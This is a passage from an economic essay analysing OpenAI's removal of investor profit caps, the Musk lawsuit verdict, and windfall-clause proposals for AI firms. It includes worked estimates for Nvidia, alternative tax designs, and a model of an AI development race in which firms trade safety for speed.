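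John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had sometimes offered opinions without any quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. Coates said the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion. Altman also testified that he didn't believe he could have got much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit any other way.

This is a good argument for creating a for-profit company but a weaker one for removing the caps, because the nonprofit might have had even more if it had kept its old claims. To judge whether removing the caps was a fair exchange, the court would have needed to compare the nonprofit's new stake with the claims it gave up, and the answer would have depended on OpenAI's chance of success.

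Another of OpenAI's witnesses, the law professor Daniel Hemel, found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He noted that some subsidiaries were larger than their parent charities. For example, a trust for a children's school controls the Hershey chocolate company. His evidence shows that OpenAI's kind of arrangement was not unusual, but it doesn't address the price.

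On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it didn't settle these questions, including whether the nonprofit received a fair price.

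### A cap that may not last

OpenAI removed its caps after six and a half years, before they had limited any large payout. An investor who expected their removal would have given the caps less weight from the start.

If investors think a cap will survive with probability q, and that removing it would cost them nothing, the cap reduces what they will pay for a stake by only q times the value of the returns above it. With a tail exponent of 1.3, a cap at 100 times the minimum return removes 19% of a stake's value if the cap is certain to survive. If investors think it has an even chance of surviving, they will pay only 9.5% less.

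A cap can also fail to change a decision if the investor doubts it will last. In the example of projects A and B, a 100-times cap led the investor to choose A, worth 5 times the stake, over B, which had a 1% chance of returning 2,000 times the stake. If the probability that the cap survives is q, B is worth 0.01 × [100q + 2,000(1 − q)] = 20 − 19q times the stake, which is more than 5 when q is below 79%. A one-in-four chance that the firm will remove the cap is therefore enough for the investor to choose B, as they would without a cap.

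Investors should set q to the chance that the cap survives in the outcomes where it would reduce payments. This may be lower than the cap's overall chance of surviving, because investors have more to gain from removing a cap when there is more money above it. If a cap would survive 95% of the time overall but only half the time after an enormous success, investors should use 50%.

Investors usually have to give something up to get a cap removed. If they give the residual claimant a fraction c of the value above the cap, and q is the probability that the cap stays, their expected cost is q + (1 − q)c times that value. In the $30.9 trillion scenario, the Foundation's 26% stake would pay about 30% as much as its old claims. If c is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the cap costs investors an expected 65% of the value above it. With c at 0.3, the investor in the example would choose B only if q was below 70%.

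OpenAI gave investors some warning that the caps might change when it wrote in its 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Investors who later obtained the right to a refund had much better protection. They would either receive uncapped shares or be able to ask for their money back with interest, so the caps cost them very little.

A cap's chance of surviving also depends on who can defend it. The nonprofit had the most to lose, but its board also controlled the company and voted unanimously for the exchange. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the exchange, but they chose to negotiate and allowed OpenAI to remove the caps. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says California secured concessions on safety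 and on the use of charitable assets.

The Foundation should discount its warrant for the same reason. The warrant can't pay until 2040, and Mowshowitz doesn't expect OpenAI to honour it. If it has an even chance of surviving until then, it is worth half as much as its terms imply. The Foundation controls the company and can refuse to give up the warrant, but it had the same power over the caps and gave them up.

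## Would a windfall clause change what AI firms do today?

A firm that signs a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The amount depends on how large those profits are compared with the world economy, whereas OpenAI's caps depended on how much each investor had put in. Under a windfall clause, shareholders keep part of every extra dollar. In the full 2020 version of their proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues urged AI firms to sign early, because a firm that already expects enormous profits has much more to lose by signing.

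The brackets in the example schedule depend on a firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would give none of its profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of those between 1% and 2%. The total would be 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. They call the schedule an illustration, so other thresholds and rates are possible.

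### What would Nvidia owe?

An AI company's profits can now reach the lowest threshold. The AI chipmaker Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which would be $261 billion a year at that rate. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund forecast of just over $128 trillion for this year's world output, so Nvidia's profits are running at about 0.2% of world output, twice the threshold.

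The schedule counts profit before tax, and operating income is closer to that measure. NVIDIA reported $77.5 billion for the quarter, or $310 billion a year at that rate. If it had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the amount above $128 billion, or 0.01 × (310 − 128) = $1.8 billion a year. By comparison, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter.

In 2018 Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought that only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed 0.1%. Nvidia was above 0.1% a year ago, when its operating income was running at $144 billion a year. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion.

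Nvidia's profits have therefore reached the threshold, but the pledge would probably not change the company's decisions, because it would still keep 99 cents of each extra dollar of profit, before tax. The table shows what a firm would owe at higher profits if world output is $128 trillion.

| Yearly profit | Share of gross world product | Owed each year | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 billion | 0.24% | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
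| $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.56 trillion | 2% | $268 billion | 10% |
| $12.8 trillion | 10% | $2.3 trillion | 18% |
| $25.6 trillion | 20% | $8.7 trillion | 34% |

Nvidia would have to earn about four times as much to reach the 20% bracket. Its operating income grew by 115% over the past year, and at that pace it would reach that level in less than two years. But companies this large rarely keep growing so fast, and at its current profit margin Nvidia would need yearly sales of about $1.9 trillion. The threshold also rises with world output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects will be $158 trillion in 2031. That would raise the start of the 20% bracket to about $1.6 trillion.

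### Is a distant promise a cheap one?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a windfall clause costs a firm little because the payments are unlikely and far in the future. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would then owe $488 billion a year. They discount these payments at 10% a year, multiply by 1% and get an expected cost today of $649 million. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

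The formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 instead, which gives $1.08 billion. The payments' start date and probability affect the result far more than this correction does. If the same payments had a 10% chance of happening and started in ten years, they would cost $207 billion today.

The pledge's cost in dollars is also a poor guide to whether it affects investment, because delay and low probability reduce the value of the profits and the pledge by the same proportion. The 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year is worth about $11 billion today, and the pledge takes 9.8% of that, the same share it would take if the profits were certain and immediate. A company with another $100 billion of ordinary business would lose about 1% of its total value, while a startup whose investors are paying only for the chance of a windfall would lose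 the full 9.8%.

The leading AI developers are somewhere in between. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. Suppose investors in ten years value such a company at ten times its yearly profit. The 20% bracket, which starts when profit reaches 1% of world output, would then start when the company is worth 10% of world output. That is $12.8 trillion in today's terms, about ten times Anthropic's current value. The pledge is a set of call options on the company, one for each bracket, so the Black-Scholes formula gives a rough price. If world output grows at the safe interest rate of 4%, the pledge costs 1.4% of the company's value at 40% volatility and 6.3% at 60%.

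For a company worth $1.27 trillion, those shares are worth about $17 billion and $80 billion. Investors might discount these amounts if they expect money to matter less in a world that AI has made rich. Even so, a leading AI firm's pledge is no longer comparable to an ordinary corporate donation. But investors would lose at most 7% of the value they had before, much less than they would under many of the caps on startups.

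Firms might accept that cost for benefits that arrive sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a pledge to help with recruiting, and they cite a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also describe the pledge as a costly signal of good intentions, but it is costly only for firms that expect a windfall, and the firms most willing to sign are those that don't. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing is evidence that a firm lacks such prospects.

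### Keeping half of the gains

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggested a stricter clause. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and humanity would receive everything above it. Bostrom thought this would cost firms almost nothing because managers and investors ordinarily ignore the small chance of profits that large, but venture investors often pay for such a chance.

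A 50% rate distorts choices much less than a full cap. In the earlier example, investors under a 100-times cap preferred project A, worth 5 times the stake, to project B, worth 1 times the stake. If they instead keep half of any return above 100 times, B's 1% chance of returning 2,000 times is worth 0.01 × (100 + 0.5 × 1,900) = 10.5 times the stake, and they choose B. The rate would have to exceed about 79% before they preferred A.

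Under a 50% rate, the threshold may not matter. Even if the pledge took half of B's entire return, B would still be worth 10 times the stake, twice as much as A. A 50% pledge can turn an investor away from an ambitious project only if that project is worth less than twice as much as the safer one before the pledge. A full cap, by contrast, can always change the choice if its threshold is low enough.

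### A 20% return after tax and the pledge

Keeping half of each extra dollar may still be too little to justify an investment. Suppose a project earns 20% a year before tax. A 25% corporate tax takes 5 percentage points and a 50% pledge takes another 10, leaving 5%. If the firm's cost of capital is 10%, the pledge stops it from making an investment that would otherwise have returned 15%.

The subtraction is correct if the firm can't deduct the donation from its taxable income. With a full deduction, the project would earn 20% × 0.5 × 0.75 = 7.5%. American companies can deduct donations only up to 10% of taxable income, and a firm in the top bracket already gives more than 18% of its profit. It could therefore deduct only part of the donation, so 5.5% is more realistic. All three figures are below the cost of capital.

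However, the 50% rate applies only to a firm earning more than $12.8 trillion a year. Without a deduction, the same project returns 11% in the 20% bracket and 14.8% in the 1% bracket, so the firm still invests. The pledge raises the return a project must earn before tax from 13.3% to 13.5% in the 1% bracket, 18.2% in the 20% bracket and 40% in the 50% bracket.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a 50% rate leaves room for innovation, and that once profits are that large, sharing the gains matters more than creating further ones. The first point is weak because the projects a firm gives up could be valuable even if it continues with others. The second is a judgment about priorities that a reader could reasonably reject.

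The timing of the deduction for investment also matters. Company accounts deduct most research spending immediately. If a firm in the 50% bracket spends an extra $1 on research, its pledge falls by 50 cents that year. The firm therefore pays half the cost and gives up half the proceeds, so the pledge doesn't change its rate of return. A firm that does the research before it reaches the bracket pays the full cost and later gives up half of the gains. AI developers are in this position today. Data centers also get less relief, because firms spread their cost over several years.

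### Taxing only returns above the cost of capital

In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a tax on mining and oil projects that starts only after investors have earned a required rate of return. Suppose a project costs $100 and pays $120 a year later, and investors require a 10% return. The first $110 is untaxed. A 50% tax takes half of the remaining $10, so investors earn 15% and still go ahead. When the outcome is certain, this kind of tax never stops investors from funding a project they would have funded without it.

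The windfall clause depends on the size of a firm's profit rather than its rate of return. If a firm has invested $20 trillion and earns $2 trillion a year, its return is 10%, which may be just enough to satisfy its investors. Under the example schedule, it would give away about $156 billion, reducing the return to 9.2%. Another firm might earn $1.28 trillion a year on an investment of $2 trillion, a return of 64%, and give away less than 1% of its profit. AI firms are spending heavily on data centers, so large profits won't necessarily mean high returns.

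Risk complicates both schemes. Suppose a $100 project has an even chance of paying $240 or nothing, so it pays $120 on average. A 50% tax on everything above $110 takes $65 if the project succeeds. Investors then expect 0.5 × 175 = $87.50, less than the $110 they need, so they refuse. If the government also refunded half the $110 shortfall after a failure, investors would expect 0.5 × 175 + 0.5 × 55 = $115 and would invest.

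Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued more generally in 1944 that a tax that refunds part of investors' losses can increase the amount they put into risky projects. Suppose an investor can stake $100 on an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $40. If a 50% tax takes half the gain and refunds half the loss, the investor gains $30 or loses $20. Doubling the stake to $200 restores the original gamble. Without the refund, an investor who stakes $100 gains $30 or loses $40, an average loss of $5.

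A windfall clause gives no refund to firms that fail, and it takes more from firms whose profits are uneven. A firm that earned 4% of gross world product one year and nothing the next would owe 46% more than a firm that earned 2% in both years. A pledge could partly solve this problem by letting firms subtract past losses and investments, with interest, before they count their profits. Investors in firms that never succeed would still get no refund, so those who back firms with a small chance of success would still lose more than the investors in the tax example with refunds.

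### A race in which safety slows firms down

A pledge that makes winning less valuable might give firms less reason to take risks to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to an existing mathematical model of an AI race to see whether it would make the race safer.

Each firm in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster if the firm wins. Safety slows development, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and each loser gets less, depending on how much it dislikes losing. A loser that considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster gets 0.5.

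Suppose the leading firm's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the rival can overtake it only by setting its own safety level just below 0.2. Winning would be worth about 0.2 to the rival, because the rival would avoid disaster only 20% of the time. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the rival would cut its own and win. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

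Now suppose every firm has pledged half the prize to good causes, and each considers a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. A donated prize is then worth 0.6 to every firm, whoever wins it. Winning becomes worth 0.8 and losing 0.55, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can raise its safety to 0.64 before the rival is tempted to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 36%.

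The table gives averages, calculated from Bova and colleagues' equations, for two firms whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 80% | 7.2% | 0.585 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

Firms in this example would sign a pledge to donate 100% of the prize but refuse one of 10%, or of any share below about 64%. A small pledge takes part of their prize and barely improves safety, while a full pledge removes their reason to race. If they considered donating only 30% as bad as a disaster, they would accept the 10% pledge too.

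Firms also have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the chance of disaster without a pledge rises to 45%. Firms would then give away the whole prize even if a donated dollar were worth only 33 cents to them. In every case the pledge takes effect only if all the competitors sign, so any one firm can block it by refusing.

### Would the leader want to keep the pledge?

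In Bova and colleagues' two-firm example, the leader would usually do better by withdrawing from a full pledge once it learned it was ahead. Their conclusion that firms would rarely want to withdraw is true only of the firms that are behind. The leader's payoff is 0.6 under a full pledge. Without one, its payoff equals its safety level, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3, as it is in 72% of races. In 56% of races, the lead is so large that the firm would be completely safe without any pledge, so it would gain nothing from giving money away.

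A smaller pledge agreed later could satisfy the leader when the race is close. If the lead is 0.2, a pledge of 71% is enough to make the leader fully safe, and it raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.71. But a firm far ahead would prefer to cancel any pledge, and it is also the most likely to have to pay.

### Too remote to slow the race?

In the model, the pledge is a share of everything the winner gets, and firms can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Under these assumptions, it doesn't matter how unlikely the windfall is, because the pledge and the danger arise in the same outcomes.

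Real firms also compete for profits far below the 20% bracket. Suppose the winner of a race has a 90% chance of earning $300 billion a year and a 10% chance of earning $2.56 trillion. Its expected profit is $526 billion a year, of which the example schedule takes an average of $28 billion, or 5.4%. In the two-firm model, a pledge of that size would cut the chance of disaster from 22.9% to 22.2%. A firm that skips safety tests to win the $300 billion market would have almost as much reason to skip them after signing the pledge.

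A lower threshold or a higher rate would do more for safety, but it would also take more from investors. In the model, the pledge works only by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Investors put money into AI firms largely because they hope to back a winner, so a pledge small enough for them to ignore will do little to slow a race. A large pledge could slow the race even before anyone earned a windfall, partly by making it harder for firms to raise money.

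That would be counterproductive if only the more cautious firms signed, because investors could move their money to the others. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms could pay in shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on windfall profits. Paying in shares doesn't reduce the cost, since $1 billion in shares costs the existing owners as much as $1 billion in cash. Exempting new investors would help attract them, but it would also shrink the pledge. After the three rounds of dilution in the earlier example, a 50% pledge on the original shares would take only 26% of the firm's profits.

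The OpenAI Foundation's warrant resembles a pledge paid in shares, but it doesn't depend on the size of the world economy, and no rival has to sign it.

### Can anyone enforce it?

The pledge would be a contract between the firm and an organization that distributes the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce it. Shareholders could object that giving away so much breaches the directors' duty to them. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, require corporate gifts to be reasonable and use the 10% limit on tax deductions for gifts as a guide. A firm with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would give away 18% of those profits, which is more than the guide.

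O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost when the firm signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been an absurd salary for a company that small, but granting the options was a defensible gamble at the time. This argument is strongest when a windfall seems remote. Directors who signed today, at an expected cost of perhaps $17 billion to $80 billion, would find the pledge harder to justify than directors who signed in 2020.

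A firm might also try to avoid the clause by moving its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. They also consider a sale of the AI to a company that hasn't signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it. Under the example schedule, a sale would usually leave the seller worse off. A business earning $2.56 trillion a year might sell for $25.6 trillion, and receiving that in a single year would raise the share owed from 10% to as much as 34%.

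Splitting the firm would work better. If a company with profits of $2.56 trillion split into two equal, independent companies and gave its shareholders stock in both, each would earn 1% of gross world product. Together they would owe $23 billion a year instead of $268 billion. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind the new companies jointly and keep combining their profits after the split.

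The most serious difficulty is that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. If investors expect the firm to escape its pledge, they will discount it, as they would a cap they expect the firm to remove. The pledge would then cost them less today, but it would also give firms in a race less reason to slow down.
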